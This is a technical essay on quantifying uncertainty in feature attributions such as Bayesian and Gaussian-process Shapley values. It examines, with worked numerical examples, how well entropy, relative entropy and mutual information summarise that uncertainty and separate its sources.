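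$$\phi \sim \mathcal{N}\big(A\,\mathbb{E}[\mathbf v],\; A\,\mathrm{Cov}(\mathbf v)\,A^\top\big).$$

To estimate the conditional expectations, GP-SHAP gives each training example a weight that reflects how closely it matches the input on the known features. If each column of a matrix $B$ holds the weights for one coalition $S$, the mean becomes $A B^\top \tilde m(X)$ and the covariance becomes $A B^\top \tilde K B A^\top$, where $\tilde m(X)$ and $\tilde K$ are the posterior mean and covariance of $f$ at the training inputs.

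The covariances between coalitions matter a good deal. In the diabetes case, suppose the value of the empty coalition is known to be 0.10 and the other three values each have a standard deviation of 0.04. The Shapley value of glucose is

$$\phi_{\text{glucose}} = \tfrac12\big[v(\text{glucose}) - v(\emptyset)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(\text{both}) - v(\text{BMI})\big].$$

Its standard deviation is 0.035 if the three errors are independent and 0.022 if they correlate at 0.9, because part of the error then cancels. The joint distribution can also rank features whose separate intervals overlap. With independent errors, the 95% intervals for glucose (0.23 to 0.37) and BMI (0.13 to 0.27) overlap, but the difference between their Shapley values is $v(\text{glucose}) - v(\text{BMI})$, which has mean 0.10 and standard deviation 0.057. The probability that glucose has the larger value is therefore 96%.

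The attributions are exactly Gaussian only for the function $f$ that the Gaussian process models. In classification, $f$ is a score that the software still has to convert into a probability, and its posterior is itself an approximation. The covariance also omits the error in estimating the weights in $B$. Because the value function uses conditional averages, it has the problem Sundararajan and Najmi described, in which a feature the model ignores gets credit because it correlates with one the model uses, and GP-SHAP puts an interval around that credit without removing it.

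If the software evaluates only a sample of $\ell$ coalitions, sampling uncertainty returns, and Chau and colleagues account for it by adding the BayesSHAP variance. In their combined method, BayesGP-SHAP, the covariance given $\sigma^2$ is

$$A_\ell B_\ell^\top \tilde K B_\ell A_\ell^\top + \sigma^2 (Z_\ell^\top W_\ell Z_\ell)^{-1},$$

where the subscript marks matrices restricted to the sampled coalitions. The first term is model uncertainty and the second is sampling uncertainty.

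The comparison used house prices in 20,640 Californian districts, with eight features. The BayesSHAP intervals were equally wide for every feature because the formula has a single error variance for the whole regression and nearly equal diagonal entries in $V_\phi$. At least in this example, a user therefore learns little from BayesSHAP about which attributions are doubtful. The GP-SHAP intervals varied in width from feature to feature. More coalitions and more training data generally narrowed both kinds of interval, especially the BayesSHAP ones.

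Uncertainty can also change how features rank. People often summarise a feature's importance by averaging the absolute values of its attributions over many cases. Chau and colleagues did this in two ways for 569 breast tumours. "Worst concave points" ranked above "worst fractal dimension" when they took the absolute value of each posterior mean. The order reversed when they took the posterior mean of the absolute value, because the attributions of "worst fractal dimension" were more uncertain. A Gaussian attribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $s$ has an expected absolute value of about $0.8s$, so uncertainty alone raises a feature's importance under the second method. They also prove that the variance of $\phi_j$ differs from a Shapley value computed on variances.

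The cost of the $2^d$ coalitions disappears if the Gaussian process has an additive structure. Mohammadi, Muandet and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes*, consider models of the form $f(x) = \sum_{T} f_T(x_T)$, with one component for each feature, each pair of features and each larger group. They define the value of a coalition as the sum of the components that involve only its members. The Shapley value then divides each component equally among the features in it:

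$$\phi_j = \sum_{T \ni j} \frac{f_T(x_T)}{|T|}.$$

The diabetes example has this form if the components are measured from the reference patient, with 0.20 for glucose alone, 0.10 for BMI alone and 0.20 for the pair. Glucose gets 0.20 plus half of 0.20, or 0.30, as before. In the Gaussian process the components are jointly Gaussian, so $\phi$ is too. The sum still runs over exponentially many groups, but each group's kernel is a product of single-feature kernels. A recursion based on Newton's identities, which relate sums of such products to sums of powers, gives the mean and variance in time that grows with the square of $d$.

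The result contains no sampling uncertainty, and no error from estimating conditional expectations because the value function doesn't use any. It applies only to models with this kernel and explains a different quantity from GP-SHAP. If the features are independent, the two value functions agree, because every component outside the coalition averages to zero. If the features are correlated, as glucose and BMI are in real patients, the two methods can give different Shapley values for the same fitted model, each with its own exact Gaussian distribution.

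## Can entropy express how uncertain an attribution is?

A posterior for $\phi_j$ is a curve, so anyone comparing hundreds of attributions needs a shorter summary. Most people use a credible interval or the standard deviation. Differential entropy also summarizes the curve's width, using a single number. It makes no assumption about the curve's shape and extends to several attributions at once.

### A single attribution

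The entropy of a Gaussian, given earlier, is a constant plus the logarithm of the standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$h(\phi_j) = \tfrac12\ln(2\pi e\sigma^2) = 1.419 + \ln\sigma \text{ nats}.$$

The entropy of a Gaussian posterior depends only on the logarithm of its standard deviation $\sigma$. Entropy therefore ranks Gaussian posteriors in the same order as $\sigma$, and one can compute either number from the other, so here entropy adds no information.

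This case covers much of the output of the Bayesian methods. The Shapley values of a Gaussian process are Gaussian. *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* proves the same for integrated gradients, a method that multiplies the feature's distance from the reference by the model's average slope along the straight line from reference to input. Differentiating, averaging and scaling a Gaussian process leave it Gaussian, provided its mean and kernel are smooth enough. The Student's t posterior of BayesLIME is almost Gaussian after a few hundred perturbations. *Information Theory and Statistics* (2015) points out that entropy is often $\ln\sigma$ plus a slightly different constant for other single-peaked distributions. For the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the Gaussian, the constant is 1.347.

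The formula doesn't contain the mean. Suppose one feature's attribution has the posterior $\mathcal N(0.30, 0.05^2)$ and another's has $\mathcal N(0.02, 0.05^2)$. Both posteriors have an entropy of −1.58 nats. The first mean is six standard deviations above zero, so that feature almost certainly raised the prediction. The second attribution has a 34% chance of being negative, so a doctor would have little idea whether that feature raised or lowered the patient's risk.

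A separate problem is that differential entropy depends on the units. Switching to percentage points raises both entropies by $\ln 100 = 4.61$ nats, to 3.03 nats. *Extropy* (2011) notes that Claude Shannon, who introduced differential entropy, already pointed out this dependence. According to *Information Theory and Point Processes* (2022), any measure of information must, at a minimum, stay the same when metric units are converted to English ones.

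Using the same unit everywhere only partly solves this. In the earlier linear model, the patients 50 and 10 glucose units above average had attributions of 0.30 ± 0.05 and 0.06 ± 0.01, which gives entropies of −1.58 and −3.19 nats. The entropies differ by $\ln 5$ only because the first patient is five times as far from the average. Both attributions come from the same coefficient, and both are six standard deviations from zero. As a patient's glucose approaches the average, the entropy goes to minus infinity, even though knowledge of the model has not changed.

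A non-linear change of scale can even reverse which of two attributions has the higher entropy. Suppose the attributions are in log-odds and a report shows $e^{\phi_j}$, the factor by which the feature multiplies the odds. The entropy of $e^{\phi_j}$ is $h(\phi_j) + \mathbb E[\phi_j]$. On the log-odds scale, $\mathcal N(1.0, 0.05^2)$ has an entropy of −1.58 nats and $\mathcal N(0.1, 0.08^2)$ has −1.11. After the conversion, the values are −0.58 and −1.01, so the first attribution now has the higher entropy.

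### Posteriors with two peaks

Entropy and the standard deviation diverge when a posterior has several peaks, as it may when two features are interchangeable. Consider an equal mixture of two Gaussians centred on −0.3 and 0.3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. The peaks barely overlap, so the entropy is about −0.88 nats, which is the entropy of one peak plus $\ln 2$ for not knowing which peak is right. If the peaks move to −3 and 3, the entropy stays the same, but the variance grows about 97-fold, from 0.0925 to 9.0025.

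| Posterior of $\phi_j$ | Standard deviation | Differential entropy (nats) | Entropy of the sign (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 0.30 ± 0.05 | 0.05 | −1.58 | 0.00 |
| Gaussian, 0.02 ± 0.05 | 0.05 | −1.58 | 0.93 |
| Gaussian, 30 ± 5 percentage points | 5 | 3.03 | 0.00 |
| Peaks at ±0.3, each ± 0.05 | 0.30 | −0.88 | 1.00 |
| Peaks at ±3, each ± 0.05 | 3.00 | −0.88 | 1.00 |
| Uniform from −0.3 to 0.3 | 0.17 | −0.51 | 1.00 |

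A Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.10 has an entropy of −0.88 nats. Someone who converted the two-peaked posterior's entropy to a standard deviation as though the posterior were Gaussian would therefore get 0.10, when the true value is 0.30 or 3.00. This conversion can underestimate the standard deviation but never overestimate it, because the Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given variance. A small variance therefore forces a low entropy, but the reverse isn't true. *Bounds on Variance for Unimodal Distributions* (2015) points out that entropy can go to minus infinity while the variance stays above a positive constant. This happens in the two-peaked posterior if the peaks stay at ±0.3 and each narrows to a point. The paper proves that entropy bounds the variance from both sides only for certain families of single-peaked distributions.

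*On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability* (2020) argues for dispersion over entropy when the values have an order. The paper is about valuing a coalition of features, but its argument applies equally to a posterior. On its account, contradictory information, as in a polarised distribution, leaves more uncertainty than no information, as in a uniform one. Entropy ranks the two distributions the other way round, as the table shows, because the uniform distribution rules out fewer values.

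I think that depends on what the analyst will do with the number. If the harm from a wrong attribution grows with the size of the error, peaks at ±3 are far worse than peaks at ±0.3, and the variance reflects this. But if the analyst is deciding whether to investigate further, one yes-or-no answer about which peak is right resolves most of the uncertainty in both cases. Entropy suits this second use because it measures how many alternatives remain, regardless of how far apart they are.

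### Several attributions at once

For $d$ attributions with a joint Gaussian posterior and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the entropy is

$$h(\phi) = \tfrac12\ln\!\big[(2\pi e)^d \det\Sigma\big] = \sum_{j=1}^d h(\phi_j) + \tfrac12\ln\det R,$$

where $R$ is the matrix of correlations. The determinant of $\Sigma$ is proportional to the squared volume of the joint credible region, so joint entropy is the logarithm of that volume plus a constant. The last term is new information compared with a list of standard deviations. It is zero for independent attributions and negative otherwise. Two attributions with standard deviations of 0.05 have a joint entropy of −3.15 nats if they are independent. A correlation of 0.9 lowers it by 0.83 nats, to −3.98, because learning one attribution would largely determine the other.

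A correlation of −0.9 lowers the entropy by the same 0.83 nats as a correlation of 0.9, but it leaves the ranking much less certain. Suppose the first attribution's mean is 0.05 higher than the second's. With a correlation of 0.9, the two attributions tend to rise and fall together, so their difference has a standard deviation of only 0.022 and the first is larger with a probability of 98.7%. With a correlation of −0.9, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.097 and the probability is only 70%.

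Joint entropy can also obscure large uncertainties when others are very small, because the determinant of the covariance matrix multiplies the variances of independent attributions instead of adding them. Suppose ten independent attributions each have a standard deviation of 0.05. If nine of the standard deviations double and the tenth falls to 0.0001, the joint entropy hardly changes, even though the tenth feature may be one that the model ignores and the user has no interest in.

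For BayesLIME, *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) derives the joint entropy of the t posterior. In the earlier notation, it is $\tfrac12\ln\det V_\phi + d\ln s$, plus a term that depends only on $d$ and the number of perturbations and quickly approaches a constant. Because $V_\phi$ shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, each doubling of the perturbations lowers the entropy by about half a bit per feature, or 10 bits for 20 features. The entropy keeps falling even after the intervals are far narrower than any difference that matters.

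### When joint entropy breaks down

For a fixed model, the total that the Shapley values must add up to can be computed from two queries. In the diabetes example the total is 0.50, so BMI's attribution is always 0.50 minus glucose's. After 100 random feature orders, each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.01, and the correlation between the two is exactly −1. All the probability therefore lies on a line in the plane, which has zero area, so $\det\Sigma = 0$ and the joint entropy is minus infinity. Neither attribution is certain, even though a joint entropy of minus infinity, read literally, would mean that both are known perfectly.

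Under model uncertainty, the sum of the attributions is usually uncertain too. Chau and colleagues show that the random Shapley values of a Gaussian process add up to the random prediction in every draw, rather than to a fixed total. In the earlier example with independent errors in the coalition values, each Shapley value had a standard deviation of 0.035, and their joint entropy was −3.95 nats. Learning the model's exact prediction for this patient would reduce the standard deviations only to 0.028, but the joint entropy would drop to minus infinity, which is far out of proportion to the knowledge gained.

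The explainer can also impose constraints of this kind. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi note that the distribution of attributions for a neural network generally has no density, and one reason is visible in their own explainer. It computes the values for all 640 points of the voltage waveform from 73 window positions, so each block of eight neighbouring points gets the same value. The posterior therefore lies in a space of at most 73 dimensions within the full 640, whatever distribution the parameters have. Their percentile maps are unaffected, because percentiles exist without a density. The distribution of a single feature's attribution can also lack a density. If LIME keeps only the most important features, the others get a coefficient of exactly zero, so the coefficient of a feature near the cut-off has a positive probability of being exactly zero, with the rest of the probability spread continuously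 over other values.

When the only constraint is a known total, one can drop any one attribution and compute the entropy of the rest. The result is the same whichever one is dropped, and in the diabetes case it is −3.19 nats. *Entropy and Source Coding for Integer-Dimensional Singular Random Variables* (Koliander, Pichler and colleagues, 2015) gives a general version. It measures density along the curve or surface that holds the probability, and takes the expected value of minus its logarithm. Its basic example is a random point on a circle, where each coordinate has a density but the pair does not. Along the line for glucose and BMI, a step of one unit in each attribution has a length of $\sqrt2$, so the entropy under this definition is $-3.19 + \ln\sqrt2 \approx -2.84$ nats.

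This definition applies only to distributions on sets with a whole-number dimension, and its value still depends on the unit of measurement. An entropy based on length can't be meaningfully compared with one based on area, because they have no common scale. Conditioning on another quantity can also increase this entropy, which cannot happen with ordinary differential entropy.

### The entropy of a question

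Most users of an attribution want to answer a question with a finite number of possible answers. The entropy of those answers is never negative, does not depend on units and exists for every posterior, with or without a density.

The simplest question is whether the feature raised or lowered the prediction. If $p$ is the posterior probability that $\phi_j$ is positive, the entropy of the sign is $-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ bits. For a Gaussian posterior, $p$ depends only on the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation, so the entropy differs between 0.30 ± 0.05 and 0.02 ± 0.05 in the table but is the same for the two patients at different distances from average glucose.

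A lender who must give the main reason for refusing a loan needs to know which feature has the largest attribution. With $d$ features, the entropy of the top feature is at most $\log_2 d$ bits, or 3.3 bits for ten features. The full ranking has $d!$ possible orders, so its entropy can reach $\log_2 d!$ bits, or 21.8 bits for ten features. The same posterior can give very different values for these entropies. Suppose the attributions of glucose, BMI and age are 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10, each ± 0.02 and independent. The three signs and the top feature are practically certain, but the ranking has an entropy of one bit because BMI and age are equally likely to come second. If BMI also had a mean of 0.30, the top feature would have an entropy of one bit, although glucose and BMI would be practically certain to be the top two.

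*The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP score in Explainable Machine Learning* (2024) found that the ranking of features could be uncertain in data on Californian house prices. SHAP values depend on the distribution of the features, and a sample of the data leaves a range of distributions possible. Median income and closeness to the ocean were the top two features across the whole range, but their order varied with a sample of 0.4% of the data. Median income came first at 4 of the 256 corner points of the range and second at the others. Computing an entropy for this order requires assigning probabilities to the possible distributions. Treating the corners as equally likely would give 0.12 bits, but nothing in the method justifies that assumption.

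*Confident Feature Ranking* (2023) notes that people often act on a feature's rank rather than its value. For importances averaged over a data set, it gives each feature an interval of ranks, and with high probability all the intervals contain the true ranks at once. The intervals show which features are hard to order, whereas a ranking entropy only measures how many orders remain plausible in total.

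The entropy of a discrete answer, such as an attribution's sign, doesn't show whether the attribution is large enough to matter. An attribution of 0.0002 ± 0.0005 has the same sign entropy as one of 0.02 ± 0.05, even though the first may be too small for its sign to matter. One remedy is to add a third answer, "too small to matter". If this answer covers values within 0.01 of zero, the smaller attribution has an entropy of zero and the larger one has an entropy of 1.37 bits.

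### Bins and priors

Extending this idea, one can divide the whole range of possible attributions into bins of width $\Delta$ and compute the entropy of the bin that contains $\phi_j$. For narrow bins it is approximately

$$H \approx h(\phi_j) - \ln\Delta.$$

With bins of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the binned entropy is 3.03 nats, the entropy of a choice among about 21 equally likely bins. Differential entropy gave the same number in percentage points, because a density per percentage point implies a bin one point wide. Binned entropy measures how many distinguishable values remain plausible, so the bin width $\Delta$ should be the smallest difference that would change a decision. The distance between two peaks still doesn't affect the entropy.

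As $\Delta$ shrinks, the entropy grows without limit, so results for different bin widths are not comparable. The rate of growth does show how many attributions can vary independently. When $\Delta$ falls by a factor of ten, the joint entropy of $d$ attributions rises by $d\ln 10$ if they vary freely, but by only $(d-1)\ln 10$ if their total is known. With wide bins, the entropy depends on where the edges fall. If bins of width 0.1 start at zero, an attribution of 0.30 ± 0.01 lies on an edge and has an entropy of one bit, while 0.35 ± 0.01 lies mid-bin and has almost none.

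*Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) describes differential entropy as meaningless on its own and recommends rate-distortion theory as the correct way to extend entropy to continuous quantities. Rate-distortion theory gives the number of bits needed to describe a value with a given average error. For a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ and a root-mean-square error of $\delta$, this is $\log_2(\sigma/\delta)$, or 2.3 bits when $\sigma = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$. Like binning, this method requires a tolerance, but it doesn't require bin edges.

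Relative entropy doesn't require choosing a tolerance. It compares the posterior $p$ with the prior $q$, and any change of unit or scale cancels in the ratio $p/q$. *From Physics to Statistics* (2026) likewise notes that entropy measured relative to a prior keeps its value under any reversible change of variable. With a prior of $\mathcal N(0, 0.2^2)$, the relative entropy is 2.04 nats for the posterior 0.30 ± 0.05 and 0.92 nats for 0.02 ± 0.05. The values differ because the first posterior's mean is further from the prior mean.

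Relative entropy, however, measures how much the data changed the analyst's beliefs, not how much doubt remains. In the earlier example of an informative prior, a prior of 0.30 ± 0.02 became a posterior of 0.312 ± 0.018. The relative entropy is only 0.19 nats, although this attribution is much more certain than either of the other two. The result also depends on the width of the prior. If the prior standard deviation is 2 instead of 0.2, the relative entropies of the other two posteriors change from 2.04 and 0.92 to 3.20 and 3.19, which are almost equal. For a very wide prior, relative entropy is a constant minus the differential entropy. The constant depends on the prior width, so the choice of width shifts relative entropy just as the choice of unit shifts differential entropy.

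Relative entropy does not require a density, but the prior must obey the same constraints as the posterior. A posterior on a line has infinite relative entropy with respect to a prior spread over the whole plane. To avoid this, one can draw parameters from the prior over $\theta$ and run the same explainer on the resulting models. Both distributions of attributions then satisfy the constraints, and their relative entropy cannot exceed that between the posterior and the prior over $\theta$. For a neural network, though, such a prior consists of the attributions of untrained networks, and it's unclear what a distance from those would mean to a user.

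### The entropy of the attribution vector

Many papers that report an entropy for an explanation compute it from a single attribution vector, with no posterior at all. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, turn each attribution into a share of the total,

$$P(j) = \frac{|\phi_j|}{\sum_k |\phi_k|},$$

and define the complexity of the explanation as the entropy of these shares. It ranges from zero to $\ln d$, and they want it to be low, since people can't take in many features at once.

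The shares are never negative and add up to one, but they are not probabilities. A share of 60% for glucose does not mean a 60% chance that glucose is responsible. An example from Bhatt and colleagues shows that complexity can be very different from uncertainty. One explainer returns $(-1, 0)$ and another returns $(0, 1)$. They disagree completely about which feature matters, yet each explanation has a complexity of zero. Their average, $(-0.5, 0.5)$, has the maximum complexity of $\ln 2$, but the average would be the same if both explainers had returned $(-0.5, 0.5)$ and did not disagree at all.

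Bhatt and colleagues use the example to motivate methods that combine explanations without making the result more complex than any of them. Here the combined explanation must have zero complexity, so it gives all the credit to one feature. This makes it simpler to read but hides the disagreement that a measure of uncertainty should show.

Later work divides this entropy by its maximum so that inputs with different numbers of features are comparable. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark of explanations for models that read documents, includes this normalized entropy among its complexity measures. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) computes it for successive parts of a language model's written reasoning and correctly interprets higher values as more diffuse attributions. Even as a measure of complexity, entropy has limits. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes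 the definition as convenient to compute but questions whether it always matches what people mean by complex. An alternative measure of complexity counts the features needed to preserve the model's performance.

Uncertainty can affect the score indirectly. Suppose one feature has an attribution of 0.5 and twenty others have true attributions of zero, which the explainer estimates with independent errors of ±0.01. Because the shares use absolute values, the errors do not cancel. Together the twenty features get about 24% of the credit, and the entropy is about 1.2 nats instead of zero. More perturbations would shrink these errors and lower the score. But if all 21 features really contributed equally, the score would be 3.04 nats however many perturbations the explainer used. We therefore cannot tell from a high score alone whether it comes from noise or from a prediction that depends on many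 features.

*Quantifying Explainable AI-introduced signal noise on ECG data with Spectral Entropy* (2026) tries to detect noise more directly. It treats the explanation of a heart recording as a signal, splits it into frequencies and computes the entropy of their shares of the power. Random attributions have a high spectral entropy because they have power at every frequency. But an explanation that gives all the credit to a single instant has the maximum spectral entropy, because a lone spike contains every frequency equally. The entropy of its credit shares across instants is zero. If every instant gets equal credit, the two values are reversed.

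Related work also uses "uncertainty" to mean spread. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026) measures how widely a vision-language model's attention is distributed over the objects in an image and calls this attention uncertainty. It uses this entropy to detect when the model describes things that are not in the image. The score may be useful for that purpose, but it would be just as high if the attention weights were computed exactly.

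In one study of credit decisions, high entropy actually meant low variation. Modarres, Louie and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Explainable Deep Learning for Credit Lending*, explained a neural network's decisions on home equity loans relative to many different reference applicants. When they restricted the references to the ten most similar applicants on the decision boundary, the standard deviation of the attributions fell, but the entropy rose from 0.121 to 0.192 for integrated gradients and from 0.119 to 0.230 for DeepLIFT, another method that compares an input with a reference. They had treated a feature's attributions under the $K$ references $r_1, \dots, r_K$ as if they were probabilities:

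$$H = -\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K A_{r_k}\ln A_{r_k}.$$

If the attributions add up to one, this is highest when every reference gives the same attribution. For ten references the maximum is $(\ln 10)/10 = 0.230$, which equals the DeepLIFT figure. Modarres and colleagues correctly interpret the increase as greater consistency, but the entropy of a distribution over possible attributions would have fallen as consistency increased. Their formula's maximum also depends on the number of references, $K$, and drops to 0.046 for 100 references, so values are comparable only if they use the same number of references.

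## Can mutual information separate the sources of attribution uncertainty?

The entropy of an attribution doesn't separate uncertainty due to sampling from uncertainty due to the model, so it can't be used on its own to decide how to reduce that uncertainty. Machine learning has a standard way to divide a prediction's entropy between two sources, and one of the two parts is a mutual information.

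### The split for predictions

Let $Y$ be the outcome for one input and $\theta$ the uncertain parameters of the model. Then

$$H(Y) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[H(Y \mid \theta)] + I(Y;\theta).$$

As with the friend's coin, the conditional entropy serves as the measure of aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information as the measure of epistemic uncertainty.

The identity is standard information theory. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) traces its use in machine learning to Neil Houlsby and colleagues, who proposed it in 2011 for active learning, where a program chooses which examples a person should label next. Houlsby's group wanted the label that would reveal the most about $\theta$. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also measures how much $\theta$ would reveal about the label. In 2018, Stefan Depeweg and colleagues,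 among others, promoted this second reading as a way to divide a prediction's uncertainty. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) calls the division a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on the features and the class of models.

Splitting predictive uncertainty into its sources can miss attribution uncertainty entirely. Suppose two equally probable models both predict a risk of 0.60. One attributes 0.40 to glucose and 0.10 to BMI, and the other does the reverse. Learning which model is right would not change the predicted risk, so the mutual information $I(Y;\theta)$ is zero, yet each feature's attribution differs by 0.30 between the models. To measure this uncertainty, the mutual information must be computed for the attribution rather than the prediction.

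### The same split for an attribution

Write $\phi_j(\theta)$ for the exact attribution under the model with parameters $\theta$, and $\hat\phi_j$ for the estimate that the explainer returns after $N$ perturbations. The corresponding split is

$$I(\hat\phi_j;\theta) = h(\hat\phi_j) - \mathbb{E}_\theta[h(\hat\phi_j \mid \theta)].$$

Sampling uncertainty now takes the place of aleatoric uncertainty, although more computing can remove it.

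If the explainer is exact, $\theta$ determines $\hat\phi_j$, so the conditional entropy is minus infinity. If the attribution also varies continuously between models, the mutual information is infinite, whether the standard deviation is 0.05 or 0.00005, because specifying a real number exactly takes unlimited information. Rounding attributions to bins of 0.01 makes the mutual information finite. But $\theta$ also determines the bin, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the binned attribution, which depends on the bin width.

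Sampling noise also makes it finite. Suppose $\phi_j(\theta)$ is Gaussian with standard deviation $\tau$ across the plausible models, and the explainer adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$. The estimate then has variance $\tau^2 + s^2$ overall and $s^2$ for a given model, so

$$I(\hat\phi_j;\theta) = \tfrac12\ln\!\big[2\pi e(\tau^2+s^2)\big] - \tfrac12\ln(2\pi e s^2) = \tfrac12\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\tau^2}{s^2}\right).$$

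The constants cancel and only the ratio of $\tau$ to $s$ remains.

| Model spread $\tau$ | Sampling noise $s$ | Mutual information (nats) | Model variance | Sampling variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 1.63 | 0.0025 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 2.31 | 0.0025 | 0.000025 |
| 0.005 | 0.0005 | 2.31 | 0.000025 | 0.00000025 |

In the first three rows, the plausible models disagree by the same amount, but the mutual information rises more than sixfold because the explainer becomes more precise. Someone who took mutual information as a measure of model uncertainty would conclude that running more perturbations had made the model less certain. In the last row, the models disagree only a tenth as much as in the third, but the mutual information is the same.

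The other half of the split, the sampling part, can't be interpreted as a share of the total uncertainty when it is negative. In the first row, the sampling part is −1.58 nats and the total entropy is −1.23 nats. They differ by 0.35 nats, as they should.

The mutual information measures how much information one reported attribution gives about the model. Engineers use the same formula for a noisy communication channel, with $\tau^2$ as the signal power and $s^2$ as the noise power. The share of the variance that comes from the model can be calculated from it as $1 - e^{-2I} = \tau^2/(\tau^2+s^2)$. This share is 50% in the first row and 99% in the third, but the mutual information does not give the size of either source.

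For predictions the ratio causes less trouble. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, prove that with many training examples, the mutual information for a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$ approaches

$$\frac{\tau_p^2}{2p(1-p)},$$

where $\tau_p$ is the standard deviation of the predicted probability. This is the Gaussian formula for a small ratio, because $p(1-p)$ is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome and $\ln(1+r) \approx r$ when $r$ is small. For a risk of 0.60 ± 0.05, it gives 0.005 nats. No amount of computing can reduce the noise in the denominator, so for a given $p$ the mutual information is proportional to the model variance and falls like $1/n$ as training data accumulate. An attribution has no such fixed noise. With an exact explainer, its mutual information remains infinite however large $n$ becomes, provided the models still disagree at all.

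### Dividing the variance

The law of total variance, used earlier, splits the variance of an attribution into $\tau^2$ from the model and $s^2$ from sampling. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) credits Depeweg and colleagues with applying this law to predictions, and describes it as the counterpart, for real-valued outcomes, of the mutual information split. The covariance of BayesGP-SHAP is a closed-form version of this decomposition for attributions. If the explainer is unbiased, extra perturbations reduce only $s^2$. An exact explainer makes $s^2$ zero and leaves $\tau^2$ unchanged.

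To estimate the two variances, an analyst can draw $M$ models and run the explainer $R$ times on each. Let $W$ be the average variance between runs on the same model, and $B$ the variance of the models' average attributions. Sampling noise adds about $W/R$ to $B$, so the model variance is about $B - W/R$. If two runs per model give $W = 0.0010$ and $B = 0.0030$, the model variance is about 0.0025, a standard deviation of 0.05. The sampling noise in a single run has a standard deviation of about 0.03.

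*Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) describes a similar distinction without a Bayesian posterior, for SHAP and two methods that describe a feature's effect over a whole data set. One kind of interval holds the model fixed and accounts only for sampling error. The other applies to the learner, the whole procedure that turns data into a model, and is computed by refitting the model $k$ times and using a t distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom.

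### Training data and training seed

Model uncertainty can have several sources. Two networks may differ because they were trained on different examples or because training began from different random seeds. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) separates the first source, data uncertainty, from the second, procedural uncertainty, by applying a general form of the law of total variance a second time.

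Suppose the training data, the training seed and the explainer's sampling have independent, additive effects on $\hat\phi_j$, with standard deviations of 0.04, 0.03 and 0.01. Their variances are 0.0016, 0.0009 and 0.0001. The data contribute 62% of the total variance and the seed 35%, regardless of the order in which the analyst considers them.

One can also divide mutual information in steps, first measuring how much information the data provide about the attribution and then how much the seed adds once the data are known. With Gaussian effects, the data get $\tfrac12\ln(26/10) = 0.48$ nats and the seed gets $\tfrac12\ln(10/1) = 1.15$. If the seed comes first, it gets only 0.21 nats and the data get 1.42. Both pairs add up to 1.63. Each source gets more credit when it comes second, because knowing the first has already removed much of the noise, and nothing in the problem determines which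 should come first. Shapley values address the same difficulty for features by averaging over the orders. One could do that here too, but the result would still depend on the explainer's noise.

Jain and Bates use this kind of two-step division to explain why deep ensembles work. A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same data that differ only in their random seeds. It measures predictive uncertainty well in practice, even though it has no obvious connection with a Bayesian posterior over parameters. Jain and Bates compare deep ensembles with the bootstrap, a frequentist method that repeatedly gives the training examples random weights and refits the model. They prove that the entropy of the refitted models' average prediction, minus the average entropy of their individual predictions, approaches the Bayesian mutual information as the training set grows.

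They then refitted networks with several seeds on each of several reweighted data sets, and split the mutual information into a part due to reweighting and a part due to the seeds. The seeds contributed more on all four tasks. On average, reweighting contributed 0.21 times as much as the seeds for CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs, and 0.55 times as much for 900 images of skin lesions. The mutual information from an ordinary deep ensemble was 83% to 94% of the seeds' contribution and ranked the test cases similarly (rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.96). The ensemble therefore measures most of the epistemic uncertainty but misses the part that comes from the data.

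The paper's division puts the data first. For independent sources, the second always gets at least as much as it would if it came first, so this order favours the seeds. The effect should be small where the mutual information is nearly proportional to the variance, but the paper doesn't report results for the reverse order.

Jain and Bates conclude that a larger ensemble may reduce uncertainty in predictions more than additional data would. This applies to attributions only if people use the ensemble itself. If a lender has deployed a single network, averaging the attributions of a hundred others does not explain that network's decisions. The proof also assumes that enough data would identify a single value of the parameters, which can be false when features are interchangeable.

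### The critique by Wimmer and colleagues

Wimmer and colleagues accept the entropy identity but argue that its parts don't measure what people use them for. They consider a classifier that has a probability distribution $Q$ over possible outcome probabilities, and they list properties, or axioms, that measures of uncertainty ought to have:

- No measure is ever negative.
- Epistemic uncertainty vanishes when $Q$ is certain.
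- Epistemic and total uncertainty are greatest when $Q$ is uniform.
- Both grow when $Q$ spreads out around the same mean.
- Aleatoric and total uncertainty grow when $Q$ moves towards equal outcome probabilities.
- Epistemic uncertainty stays the same when $Q$ moves without changing shape.

Wimmer and colleagues' main example is a coin whose probability of heads is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The total uncertainty about a toss is one bit. If the bias is known, the entropy averages 0.72 bits, so the epistemic part is only 0.28 bits, even though a uniform distribution is the usual way to represent complete ignorance. If the coin instead has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability, the epistemic part is the whole bit, although the observer knows that every toss will give the same result. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather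 than ignorance.

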